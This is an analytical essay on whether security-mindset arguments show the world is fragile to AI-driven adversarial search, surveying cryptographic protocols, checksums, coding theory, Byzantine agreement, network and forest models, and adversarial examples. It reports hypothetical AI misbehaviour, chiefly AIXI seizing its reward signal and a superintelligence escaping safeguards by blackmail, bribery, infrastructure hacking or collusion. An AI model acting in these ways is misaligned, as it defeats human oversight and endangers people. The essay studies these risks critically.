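# Security mindset and adversarial search as reasons to expect a fragile world

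## The argument from computer security to a fragile world

Computer security deals with people who try to make systems misbehave. Its practitioners learn early that a program can run for years without trouble and still fail soon after a competent person sets out to break it. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think the same holds far outside computing. They think the systems people depend on have lasted partly because most of what goes wrong with them is accidental, and that an AI that searched hard for weak points would find plenty.

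In this literature, an optimizer is a process that searches for the actions that best serve some goal. The fragile-world view holds that exploitable weaknesses are so plentiful that a capable optimizer could easily cause catastrophe. The robust-world view holds that variety, friction, repair and the resources required make catastrophe hard to cause, even for a capable optimizer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, did much to shape the current fragile-world argument. He wrote two dialogues on it in 2017 and then, with MIRI's president Nate Soares, the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The dialogues start from the security mindset, a habit of thought that security professionals had already described.

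### Accidents and attackers

In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier describes opening an ant farm, a children's toy, and finding a card instead of ants. The buyer wrote an address on the card, and the company mailed ants there. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants could be mailed, but Schneier noticed that anyone could use the card to have live ants sent to someone else. He had a similar thought about SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier linked to one owner. Buyers paint it on their valuables as proof of ownership, and Schneier proposed painting it on someone else's and then calling the police.

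Both products work well for people who use them as intended. Schneier says engineers think about how to make a thing work, while security people think about how to make it fail. Several readers objected that good engineers routinely plan for failure. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, answered that engineers mostly examine unintelligent failures, such as a flood that changes the soil under a building, whereas security people examine failures that somebody causes on purpose. Cahalan also conceded that natural and freak events are often orders of magnitude more likely than malicious misuse.

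A random failure is a fault that occurs independently of how much harm it does. For example, lightning strikes a power line regardless of who needs the power. Adversarial search, by contrast, is any process, malicious or not, that selects for the inputs or actions that make a system misbehave. A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody could use against a system, and an exploit is a working method of using it.

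The computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham made the same distinction in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), using two imaginary machines. Murphy's computer, named for the law that whatever can go wrong will, fails by chance. Satan's computer is a network under an enemy's control, and its answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Anderson and Needham worked on cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of perhaps two to five messages that machines use to establish each other's identity.

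One of their cases comes from a large British bank that wanted its teller machines to keep paying out while its mainframes were busy overnight. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip, where the machine could check it, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the other person's money. He taught the trick to others, and the bank eventually moved to fully online checking. Ordinary wear would hardly ever have exposed this flaw, because a scratched strip becomes unreadable instead of showing a stranger's valid account number.

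Flaws of this sort can also survive expert reading. Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco published a protocol in 1982, and nobody noticed for twelve years that the recipient of a message could use it to impersonate the sender. Gavin Lowe found an attack on a protocol that Needham himself had designed with Michael Schroeder seventeen years earlier. Lowe's attacker sits between two honest parties and relays their messages. This resembles a trick for beating a grandmaster at postal chess, which is to play two grandmasters at once, one as white and one as black, and pass each one's moves to the other. The repair was to put the parties' names in the messages.

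These protocols were a few lines long and open to specialists, so their history is good evidence that a system with a clean record can still have a serious flaw. It is weaker evidence that such flaws lead to disaster. Anderson and Needham report that in surveys of banking systems and electricity meters, the great majority of security failures came from opportunists exploiting design and management blunders. One prepayment meter protected the amount of credit on a token but not the tariff, so a token priced at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour would run the meter almost for ever. Thieves who can find mistakes like that have little reason to look for subtle flaws of the kind that can go unnoticed for seventeen years.

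### The one-kilobyte example

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) uses a numerical example to show the difference between finding a flaw by chance and searching for one. Coral, a fictional security professional, imagines a system that takes in one kilobyte of input per session and receives a billion inputs every second. The system does something its designer did not intend on 10^100 of the possible inputs.

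One kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 possible inputs, or about 10^2400. The chance that one random input misbehaves is therefore

10^100 / 10^2400 = 10^−2300.

The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, which is roughly 4.4 × 10^17 seconds. At a billion inputs per second, a machine running since the beginning would have received about 4.4 × 10^26 of them. The chance that even one was a misbehaving input is at most

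4.4 × 10^26 × 10^−2300 ≈ 4 × 10^−2274,

a decimal point followed by 2,273 zeros and then a 4. Adding more computers does not help in any practical sense.

Someone who understands the system can do much better than drawing inputs at random. Since 10^100 is about 2^332, the example matches a fault that appears only when some 7,668 of the 8,000 bits take particular values and the other 332 can be anything. A person who finds those values by reading the code can write a bad input on the first attempt. Even without the code, a searcher may be able to tell when a guess has got one step further into the program, and can then work out one byte at a time. This takes at most 256 guesses for each of about 960 bytes, or fewer than 250,000 in total, which is about a quarter of a millisecond at Coral's rate. The difficulty of the search therefore depends much more on how much the searcher learns from each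 attempt than on the number of possible inputs.

The clever searcher in the example would do no better than chance if the code were opaque and a wrong guess revealed nothing, and cryptographers design ciphers with that aim. The example also assumes that there are a googol of bad inputs to find. Coral grants that if a system has no misbehaving states at all, the enemy's intelligence is irrelevant. The arithmetic therefore shows that random testing gives almost no evidence about rare faults, but we have to observe real systems to learn how many contain rare faults that a searcher can reach.

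The arithmetic does answer one objection from engineers. The computer scientist Ed Felten responded to Schneier in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* (2008), on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A reader commented there that chance, given a few billion events, is more devious than any human adversary. A few billion random events will turn up faults that occur about once in a billion, but almost never anything much rarer.

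Another reader gave the example of file formats that mark the start and end of an attachment with a random string. Many programmers would not check whether the attachment already contains that string. The reader estimated the odds of an accidental clash at about 1 in 2^192. But if the program builds its "random" string from the machine's identifier, the time and a counter, someone who knows these can plant the string in a file, which raises the odds of a clash in the same program to about 1 in 100 or higher.

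### Optimization without an enemy

Amber concludes that programmers are in a battle of wits with somebody who may be cleverer than they are. Coral calls that almost right, but says, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Ordinary users send inputs without regard to whether they trigger a fault, but anything that picks inputs for their results will push the system towards a strange state if that state happens to score well, however rare it would be by chance. Malice is one source of such pressure. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (Yudkowsky, 2017), the sequel to the first dialogue, extends the point to any complex system under strong optimization pressure, whether the pressure comes from outside or from a part of the system itself.

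AIXI, a mathematical model of general intelligence devised by Marcus Hutter, is an example of pressure from inside. It chooses whatever actions will maximize a numerical reward signal. Hutter imagined that its makers would control the signal and use it to train AIXI to do useful things. As Arbital's *AI safety mindset* recounts, Hutter's student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the signal from its makers than by doing what they want. This would require neither malice nor a malfunction. The example is less informative about trained AI systems, because AIXI maximizes reward by definition, and critics argue that training does not produce an adversary.

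Yudkowsky also holds that adversarial search changes the type of problem a designer faces. A bridge engineer needs to find one design *d* that stands up (∃*d* Stands(*d*)), while a security engineer needs a design that resists every attack *a* within the opponents' reach (∃*d* ∀*a* Resists(*d*, *a*)). The extra "for all" makes success harder to reach and harder to recognize, since a design that has resisted every attack so far may fail against the next. The contrast is somewhat overdrawn, because a bridge must also stand under every load within its limits. But engineers can usually bound wind and traffic, and they have no comparable bound on what an attacker may think of.

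### Removing the assumption

Yudkowsky uses "security mindset" more strictly than Schneier does. His character Coral distinguishes it from ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking them. Suppose a computer keeps a file of its users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will read the file and hides it in a protected part of the disk. A more anxious one encrypts the file and hides the key somewhere else. Coral explains that using seven keys in seven hiding places would add little security, because an attacker who has found two of the keys has probably found a way to read the disk directly and can get the other five as well.

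The better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password and impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file still has nothing that the login screen will accept, so safety no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file. Coral would still protect the file as a second line of defence, in case the hash turns out to have a secret flaw.

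Yudkowsky borrowed a story from Felten's post for the same purpose. Companies that did not want replies to their automatic emails often gave donotreply.com as the return domain, although they did not own it. Someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. A careful company might have foreseen this and judged how dangerous it was. Felten preferred to treat the use of a domain the company did not own as a fault and fix it without waiting to learn whether it could do harm, because a clever adversary can sometimes combine several harmless failures into a serious one.

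This way of working takes a lot of time and effort. A system's attack surface is every point where an outsider can act on it, and Coral treats each exposed part as a liability, along with every part it touches, and so on inwards. Coral says that OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, can't do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because its developers couldn't review that much code to their standard. For a novel project, Coral's optimistic minimum is 50% more development time or two more years, whichever is less. Hashing also needs a designer who is free to change the whole login system. A country's food supply has no such designer, so its defenders must mostly block the attacks they can think of, and Coral trusts that part of security least.

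### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky's dialogues and the 2025 book supply the argument in pieces. Laid out in order, it has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Many systems have faced only random failure. Designers test them on typical inputs and expected loads, and operators learn from accidents. Theory can show how little a clean record of that sort guarantees. The history of each system shows whether the premise is true of it, and it is plainly less true of banks, which thieves have attacked for as long as there have been banks, than of equipment that nobody has yet had a motive to break.

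2. Adversarial search finds faults that such testing missed. The old protocols are early evidence. Stronger evidence comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers measure how a system does on ordinary inputs and then on inputs chosen to defeat it, and from searches of software already in wide use.

3. Capable AI searches better than people do. Here the best evidence is what AI systems find in real software that human experts had already examined, and at what cost. A high score on a set of practice problems is weaker support, because the people who wrote the problems put the flaws there.

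4. AI will search the world, and will not stop at software. For this to hold, AI systems must go looking for weaknesses, either because someone tells them to or because a weakness helps with some other task. Incidents with AI agents bear on that. Markets, laws, human minds and living things must also have weaknesses that search can reach, which is a question for economics, psychology and biology. The commonest reply from the robust side is that the world is not one engineered system with a specification to exploit.

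5. Repair will not keep up. The relevant evidence is how quickly people fix known flaws, how often criminals use the flaws that stay open, and what forecasters expect of both. AI can act on either side of this race. Schneier wrote more recently, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, that AI systems are getting better at patching vulnerabilities as well as at finding them.

The conclusion is that people should expect the world to be fragile in the face of a capable optimizer.

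Someone could accept all five premises and still doubt the conclusion, because the premises establish only that many things would break. A catastrophe requires breakages that are very large or that compound, and the closest thing to an argument for that in the security literature is Felten's remark about stacking harmless failures. A reader of Yudkowsky's second dialogue raised a similar doubt from experience in fraud prevention. Identity thieves already hold most people's credit card details, the reader wrote, yet individual losses are small, banks can refund them, and companies treat fraud as a minor yearly cost. The reader argued that if security experts were right about how dangerous every hole is, the financial system should be close to collapse. Another reader replied that many small holes are a reason to be unsure how large they might become. This reply is fair, but it supports caution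 more than a confident forecast of fragility.

### The safeguards and the world

Arguments from computer security can be about the safeguards on an AI system (its training, its monitoring, and the limits on what it can reach) or about the world the system acts on. Writers often conflate the two, but one can be weak while the other is strong. An AI could escape weak safeguards and still fail to do catastrophic damage because the world is robust. If the world is fragile, a person who directs an AI at the right weakness remains a danger even when the safeguards hold. The main subject here is the robustness of the world.

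Yudkowsky and Soares apply computer security chiefly to the safeguards, in a chapter called "A Cursed Problem". The chapter is about alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 10*, they describe the challenge as getting a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans at almost every mental task, to do useful work reliably and without catastrophe. According to the journalist Jakub Kraus's review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), the chapter compares this task with three kinds of engineering. Defects in a space probe often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. Reactions in a nuclear reactor can run away faster than its operators can respond. Computer defences must hold in every odd case that an intelligent attacker might exploit, and a superintelligence could itself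 be the attacker that the defences are meant to contain.

Yudkowsky and Soares give other reasons for thinking the world would lose. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) lists some of the routes they have in mind: an AI might pay people to act for it, blackmail them with stolen secrets, or hack the systems that control critical infrastructure. They do not claim to know which route it would take, and they compare this to playing Stockfish, a chess program that will beat any human although nobody can predict its moves. They think even an AI on the level of a moderately gifted human genius would win, since it could copy itself, think faster and work without breaks.

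The chess comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky and Soares draw from it. Stockfish starts with as many pieces as its opponent, and it can work out the consequences of a move without making it. An AI in conflict with humanity would start with far fewer resources and would have to learn many facts by acting, where people could notice. Kraus makes the related point that intelligence is not the same as power, and observes that each obstacle in the book's fictional takeover is also an opportunity for defence. AI companies could guard their models against theft, biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI monitors could read a suspect system's messages. Many other capable AI systems might also stand in its way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans would not know how to steer those other systems either, so the systems might collude and leave humanity out.

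## What theory says about random faults and chosen ones

Yudkowsky made up the numbers in the one-kilobyte example, so it can't show how large the gap between chance and search usually is. In several other settings, mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out how a system does on typical faults (the average case) and on the faults that hurt it most (the worst case). Sometimes the gap is a factor of billions, and sometimes a few extra machines are enough to cover it. These settings are simple enough to analyse exactly, so each leaves out much of what complicates real systems.

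### Checksums

A checksum is a short number that a sender computes from a message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the computation, and a mismatch shows that something changed on the way. A common kind is the cyclic redundancy code (CRC), which treats the message as a polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial and keeps the remainder. A 32-bit checksum has 2^32 possible values, so a thoroughly scrambled message has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing. A 32-bit CRC also catches every change to sufficiently few bits and every burst of damage up to 32 bits long.

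In *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015) suggest choosing a code that catches any number of flipped bits an aircraft system is expected to encounter in its working life. Their advice depends on the faults being random and independent, a condition that can fail even without an attacker. For example, a fault in the part of a message that gives its length can make the receiver look for the checksum in the wrong place.

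An attacker can defeat the checksum every time, because the method is public. He changes the message, computes the new checksum and attaches it. Encrypting both doesn't necessarily stop him, as Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner (2001), in *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, found when they examined Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), the encryption scheme in early Wi-Fi equipment. WEP took a message *M*, appended its CRC *c*(*M*), and combined the result with a stream of secret bits *K*:

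*C* = (*M*, *c*(*M*)) ⊕ *K*.

The symbol ⊕ means "flip each bit on the left wherever the string on the right has a 1". CRCs are linear, which means that, up to a constant anyone can compute,

*c*(*M* ⊕ *D*) = *c*(*M*) ⊕ *c*(*D*).

To make the change *D*, an attacker therefore XORs (*D*, *c*(*D*)) into the encrypted message in transit. When the receiver removes *K*, the result is *M* ⊕ *D* followed by *c*(*M*) ⊕ *c*(*D*), which is the correct checksum for the altered message. The attacker doesn't need to know *K* or *M*. Some manufacturers had lengthened the secret key from 40 bits to 104, which made it infeasible to guess, but this attack works without the key.

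The remedy is a message authentication code, a checksum that depends on a secret key. If the code is sound, someone without the key can only guess, and a 32-bit code lets a forgery through about once in 4.3 billion attempts, the same rate as for random damage. Attackers can try many times, so designers usually prefer longer codes. A 128-bit code adds 16 bytes, or about 1%, to a 1,500-byte packet and cuts the chance of a lucky guess to about 1 in 3 × 10^38. Cryptographers have built such codes from the CRC by choosing the dividing polynomial at random and keeping it secret. Most codes in use rely on the assumption that nobody will find an attack on the underlying cipher that is faster than guessing. Decades of failed attempts support that assumption but don't prove it.

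WEP's users already shared a secret key, so its designers could have used a keyed code with very little extra effort. By the time Borisov and colleagues published, manufacturers had built the weaker scheme into their hardware.

### Error-correcting codes

A checksum only detects errors, while an error-correcting code adds enough redundancy for the receiver to repair them. Its rate is the fraction of the transmitted bits that carry the message, so a code of rate 0.5 doubles a message's length.

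The theory has had two branches from the start, as Alrabiah and Guruswami (2026), in *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels*, explain. In Claude Shannon's model, the channel flips each bit at random with probability *p*. In Richard Hamming's model, an opponent may flip any bits he likes, up to a fraction *p* of them. Shannon settled the random case in 1948. Messages can get through with a vanishing chance of error at any rate below

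1 − *h*(*p*), where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This is positive for every *p* below one half. At *p* = 0.1 it is 0.53, and at *p* = 0.3 it is 0.12, so a sender can communicate reliably by using about eight and a half bits for each bit of message, even though the channel corrupts 30% of them. At *p* = 0.5 the output carries no information about the message.

An opponent who chooses which bits to flip can defeat every code at half that level. Suppose two codewords (the strings that stand for two different messages) differ in *d* positions. By flipping *d*/2 bits, the opponent can turn one into a string equally far from both, and the receiver cannot tell which one the sender meant. A code that is safe against a fraction *p* of chosen flips must therefore have codewords that all differ from each other in more than a fraction 2*p* of their positions.

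A counting argument, due to Morris Plotkin, limits how far apart many codewords can be. Take *M* codewords and look at a single position. If *k* of them have a 1 there, then *k*(*M* − *k*) pairs disagree, which is at most *M*²/4. There are *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs in all, so the fraction that disagree is at most

*M* / (2(*M* − 1)).

The same limit holds at every position, so it also applies to the average distance between codewords. The limit is two thirds with four codewords and 0.505 with a hundred, and it falls towards one half as *M* grows. The closest pair can't be further apart than the average pair, so as *M* grows, 2*p* can't stay above one half and *p* can't stay above one quarter. *Generalized List Decoding* (2019) explains that when *p* is above one quarter, the number of usable codewords stays below a fixed limit however long they are. Just below one quarter, the number can grow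 exponentially with length.

Random flips do much less harm than chosen ones. Suppose two codewords of 1,000 bits differ in 500 places, and the channel flips 30% of all bits at random. About 150 of the flips will land among those 500 places, give or take 10. Confusing the receiver takes 250 flips there, nearly ten standard deviations above the average. An opponent who chooses where the same 300 flips go can put 250 of them in those places.

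The worst case is also harder to analyse. When an adversary chooses which 10% of bits to flip, the best general construction gives a rate of 0.28, and nobody knows the true maximum. A bound from 1977 shows it is at most 0.47, compared with 0.53 for random flips. Nobody improved a companion bound, which is tighter when codewords may be fairly close together, for nearly five decades, until Alrabiah and Guruswami did in August 2026.

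Much of the opponent's advantage comes from what he can see. Guruswami and Smith (2010), in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, built codes in which the sender makes some random choices while encoding. An opponent who must pick the flips before seeing the transmission does no better than random noise, and the rate 1 − *h*(*p*) is available. If he can look at each bit as it passes and decide whether to flip it, the limit of one quarter applies again. Sender and receiver can also remove most of his advantage by sharing a secret. They can use it to scramble the order of the bits, so that the flips he aims at particular places land at random.

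A third way is list decoding, which only requires the receiver to produce a short list of candidate messages that includes the right one. Codes exist that do this at rates up to 1 − *h*(*p*), even when an adversary chooses which bits to flip. If the sender has signed the message, the receiver can pick out the genuine candidate.

### Agreement among computers

Critical systems often run on several computers, so that the rest can carry on if one fails. The computers must agree on things such as the order in which to process payments. How many are needed depends on whether a faulty computer stops or sends false messages.

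Let *n* be the number of machines and *f* the number that may fail. Assume that the network is sometimes slow and that nobody knows a safe limit on how long a message may take. Then a machine can't distinguish a crashed colleague from a slow one, and it must be ready to act on *n* − *f* replies. Two groups of *n* − *f* machines have at least *n* − 2*f* members in common. If machines only crash, one common member is enough to stop the groups from reaching contradictory decisions, so

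*n* − 2*f* ≥ 1, or *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1.

If faulty machines may send anything at all, up to *f* of the common members might tell each group a different story. At least one common member must be honest, which requires

*n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, or *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

Surviving one crash takes three machines, and surviving one liar takes four. For ten faults the numbers are 21 and 31.

The lying case comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes the machines as generals around an enemy city, some of them traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The paper assumes that every message arrives intact and that the receiver knows who sent it. It also makes timing easier by assuming that a general can notice when a message is missing, which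 in practice means a known time limit.

Even so, three generals can't cope with one traitor. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that he was ordered to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages either way, so he must attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the order to retreat. So when the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. Lamport and colleagues extended this to larger groups by letting each of three generals play the parts of up to *m* generals in the larger group. Any method by which 3*m* generals could cope with *m* traitors would then let three cope with one, which is impossible. With four generals, the three lieutenants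 can compare the orders they received and follow the majority.

The gap depends on the assumptions. If messages arrive within a known time, *f* + 1 machines are enough to survive *f* crashes, since one survivor can carry on, while tolerating *f* machines that send false messages takes 3*f* + 1, nearly three times as many. Lamport and colleagues showed that, under the same timing, unforgeable signatures let a system tolerate any number of such machines, because the others can detect a machine that signs two different orders. If delays are unknown, the system still needs 3*f* + 1 machines even with signatures.

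Arbitrary faults also happen by accident. Lamport and colleagues mention two processors that read a clock just as it advances and get different times. All these formulas take *f* as given, which is reasonable for independent crashes because many machines rarely crash at the same moment. But an attacker who finds a flaw in software that all the machines run can take over all of them at once, and then having 3*f* + 1 machines gives no protection. Designers can reduce that danger by running different software on different machines, but this is much more expensive than buying a fourth machine.

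### Networks

A network can lose nodes by chance, which is random failure, or because somebody removes the most important ones, which is an attack. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared the two on computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one network, the links joined nodes at random, so most nodes had about four. The other was "scale-free". It grew one node at a time, and new nodes were more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produced a great many nodes with one or two links and a few hubs with very many. Albert and colleagues measured the average length of the shortest path between two nodes, and then the size of the largest connected piece.

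When Albert and colleagues removed 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random, the average path did not lengthen, because nearly all the lost nodes had few links. When they removed the 5% with the most links, the average path doubled. The network fell apart after losing about 18% of its nodes, starting with the most linked. Under random removal, the main piece shrank slowly and showed only a faint sign of breaking up, at about 75%. The evenly linked network broke up at about 28%, and how they chose the nodes made little difference because it had no hubs to target. *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks* reports the same pattern in a similar test, with paths almost twice as long after the loss of the top 2%.

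Albert and colleagues then tested two real maps. One showed the links between the 6,209 separately run networks that made up the Internet, most of them belonging to service providers and large organizations. Removing 2.5% of the networks at random had no effect on path length, while removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it, and the map broke up once the best-connected 3% or so were gone. For comparison, about 0.33% of Internet routers were out of order at any time. The other map, a sample of the web with 325,729 pages, broke up after losing the 6.7% with the most outgoing links. Albert and colleagues concluded that these networks' tolerance of accidents comes with weakness to attack.

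Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, replied that this picture is wrong for the Internet's physical equipment. Routers, the machines that pass data along, can handle only limited traffic, so each can have many slow connections or a few fast ones. Long-distance cables are expensive, so operators collect traffic from many users near the edge and send it over a few fast lines. The routers with the most connections therefore sit at the edge, and losing one cuts off only its local users. Abilene, a US academic network whose operators published its full layout, had a core of routers in 11 cities, each with a handful of fast links.

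The number of links each node has does not determine how the nodes are connected. Doyle and colleagues showed this by building small networks with exactly the same list of link counts. In one the hubs sat in the middle, as in the scale-free model, and in another they sat at the edge, as in Abilene. With realistic routers, the network with central hubs could carry 4.9 billion bits per second, and the one with hubs at the edge could carry 576 billion, almost 120 times as much. They then removed the router whose loss would do each network the most damage, then the next most damaging, up to about a fifth of all routers, and let the traffic find new routes. The network with hubs at the edge held up well, and even after heavy damage it carried more traffic than the other did intact.

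Part of the disagreement is about which network to study. Albert and colleagues removed whole providers from a map of the connections between them, while Doyle and colleagues removed individual routers. Losing the largest 3% of providers would be serious, but it would be a much bigger event than losing a few routers. Doyle and colleagues' reply is convincing on its main point, that link counts alone are not enough to show that a network has a weak centre.

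Doyle and colleagues distinguish components that "fail off", by disappearing, from components that "fail on", by continuing to run and misbehaving. The Internet's protocols route around missing parts very well. But Doyle and colleagues call the Internet extremely fragile to worms, spam and floods of bogus traffic, which exploit the same mechanisms that make it adaptable. A test that only removes nodes could not have found this weakness.

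### Tuning against common shocks

The idea that the Internet is robust to the shocks its designers planned for and fragile to others comes from a more general model. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1999) proposes this model for any system that engineering or natural selection has tuned for high output despite a known hazard. Carlson and Doyle usually illustrate it with a forest.

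The forest is a grid in which each cell may hold a tree. Sparks fall more often in some places than in others, and each one burns every tree connected to the one it hits. If trees grow at random, a dense forest is one connected mass and a single spark can destroy most of it. A planner can leave lines of cells empty as firebreaks and keep the rest full, which gives more timber than any random forest. Firebreaks use up land, so the planner has to decide where they help most.

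A simplified version, along the lines of *Re-inventing Willis*, a critical commentary on the model, shows the result. Suppose *p* sparks fall on each unit of land per year, and the planner divides the land into square patches of side *l*. Each spark burns one patch, so the yearly loss per unit of land is *p* × *l*². Each patch has four sides and shares each of them with a neighbour, so there is a length 2/*l* of firebreak per unit of land. If a unit of firebreak costs *c* per year, the total cost is

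*p l*² + 2*c*/*l*,

which is smallest when *l*³ = *c*/*p*. An area with a thousand times fewer sparks should therefore have patches ten times as wide, with a hundred times the area.

Suppose half of a forest gets 1,000 sparks for every one that falls in the other half. The planner uses firebreaks to divide the busy half into patches of area 1, but leaves patches of area 100 in the quiet half because firebreaks there would rarely be useful. If each fire burns the patch where it starts, the average fire burns an area of (1,000 × 1 + 1 × 100)/1,001, or about 1.1. An arsonist who knows the layout can drop a match in the quiet half and burn 100, about ninety times as much. Fires also burn 100 if the climate changes and lightning moves to the quiet half.

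If the same total length of firebreak were spread evenly, every patch would have an area of about 3.3. The average fire would be three times as large as under the tuned plan, but the worst fire would be one-thirtieth as large. The even plan is therefore better if the planner expects arson rather than lightning.

*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* adds a dislike of large losses to the model and finds that disastrous fires become far less likely. In the simplified version, a planner who counts the square of the area burned would make *l* proportional to *p*^(−1/5). The quiet patches would then be about 16 times as large as the busy ones, instead of 100 times. Tuning for efficiency leads to severe fragility only if the designer doesn't worry much about rare disasters. Builders of dams and aircraft worry about them, though some other designers may not.

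Carlson and Doyle mainly wanted to explain why the sizes of disasters often follow a power law, in which very large disasters are rarer than small ones but much more common than a bell curve would predict. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that they got this power law by assuming three others. The objection is fair, but their model needs only a trade-off between the cost of protection and the chance of harm to produce the uneven patches. The damage is also limited, because one match burns only one patch. Someone who wants to burn the whole forest must light every patch or first plant trees in the firebreaks. Trees in the firebreaks are a flaw in the design itself, and Carlson and Doyle count sensitivity to such flaws as another feature of tuned systems.

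### Noise in many dimensions

Another gap follows from geometry. It concerns systems that take in a very large number of values at once, such as a program that says what is in a picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 values, and a mathematician can treat it as one point in a space with that many dimensions. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1, and add random noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to each of them separately. The square of the noise's total length is the sum of 150,528 squares that average σ² each, so its typical length is

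σ√*n* = 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 38.8.

If the program gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, how far is a typical noisy copy from the nearest picture that the program gets wrong?

The easiest case to work out has a flat boundary between the errors and everything else. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it has standard deviation 0.1 however many dimensions there are. It exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so if 1% of noisy copies cross the boundary, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 from the original picture. Half of the noisy copies are closer to the boundary than the original and half are farther away, so the median copy is also 0.23 from an error.

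Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, point out that no other arrangement can do better. By a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all sets of errors that contain 1% of the noisy copies, the flat one keeps the median copy furthest away. If the errors are scattered or curl around the original, the median copy is closer than 0.23. In general, with an error rate μ below one half, the distance is at most

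−σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ gives the number of standard deviations below which a fraction μ of a bell curve lies. At μ = 0.01 it is −2.33.

Random noise of length 38.8 causes an error one time in a hundred, while a well-aimed change of length 0.23 is enough to cause one in at least half of the noisy copies. The ratio of the two lengths is about 170. The noise level cancels out of this ratio, leaving √*n*/2.33, where *n* is the number of values, so the gap grows with the square root of *n*. For pictures with 3,072 values, Ford and colleagues give a noise length of 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to an error. In three dimensions there is no such gap, because typical noise has length 0.17 and doesn't reach the boundary.

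Random noise is so inefficient because it spreads over all 150,528 directions and almost none of it points towards the boundary, while an attacker points the whole change that way.

Making errors rarer helps little. If the program got only one noisy copy in a billion wrong, the limit would rise from 0.23 to 0.60, still about 65 times shorter than the noise. Moving the boundary as far away as the noise reaches would take an error rate of about 10^−32,700, and as in the one-kilobyte example, random testing could never detect errors that rare.

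The theorem guarantees that nearby errors exist but gives no method for finding them, although tests on trained classifiers give some evidence of how hard that is. It covers noisy copies of a picture, and for the original picture the figure of 0.23 is exact only if the boundary is flat. It also applies only to systems that make some errors when noise is added. People would hardly ever mistake the subject of a picture with this much noise, so high dimension alone does not imply that a small change could fool them.

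### How the gaps compare

The ratios in the table measure different things (chances, thresholds, machines, damage and distances), so they should be compared only roughly.

| Setting | Random faults | Chosen faults | Ratio | What narrows the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit checksum | misses 1 change in 4.3 billion | misses every well-made change | 4.3 billion | a secret key |
| Binary error-correcting code | copes with any flip rate below 1/2 | copes only below 1/4 | 2 | a shared secret, or a short list of answers |
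| Agreement with *f* faulty machines, delays unknown | 2*f* + 1 machines | 3*f* + 1 machines | at most 1.5 | *f* more machines |
| Scale-free network model | breaks up near 75% removed | breaks up near 18% removed | about 4 | hubs at the edge, or no hubs |
| Tuned forest, example above | average fire burns 1.1 | worst fire burns 100 | about 90 | evenly spaced firebreaks |
| Picture with 150,528 values, 1% errors in noise | noise of length 38.8 | change of length 0.23 | about 170 | far fewer errors, with slow gains |

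The largest gap in the table is also one of the easiest to close, with a keyed code that adds about 1% to a packet. Similarly, an operator who already runs three machines to survive a crash needs only one more to survive a machine that sends false messages. Worst-case robustness sometimes takes few extra resources if somebody designs for it. In these cases the designers controlled the whole system, could say exactly what an attacker could do, and could act before the equipment shipped. By contrast, the forest planner must give up some average performance to limit the worst fire, and for the picture classifier even a ten-million-fold cut in errors raises the limit on the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.60.

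## Experiments that attack machine-learning systems

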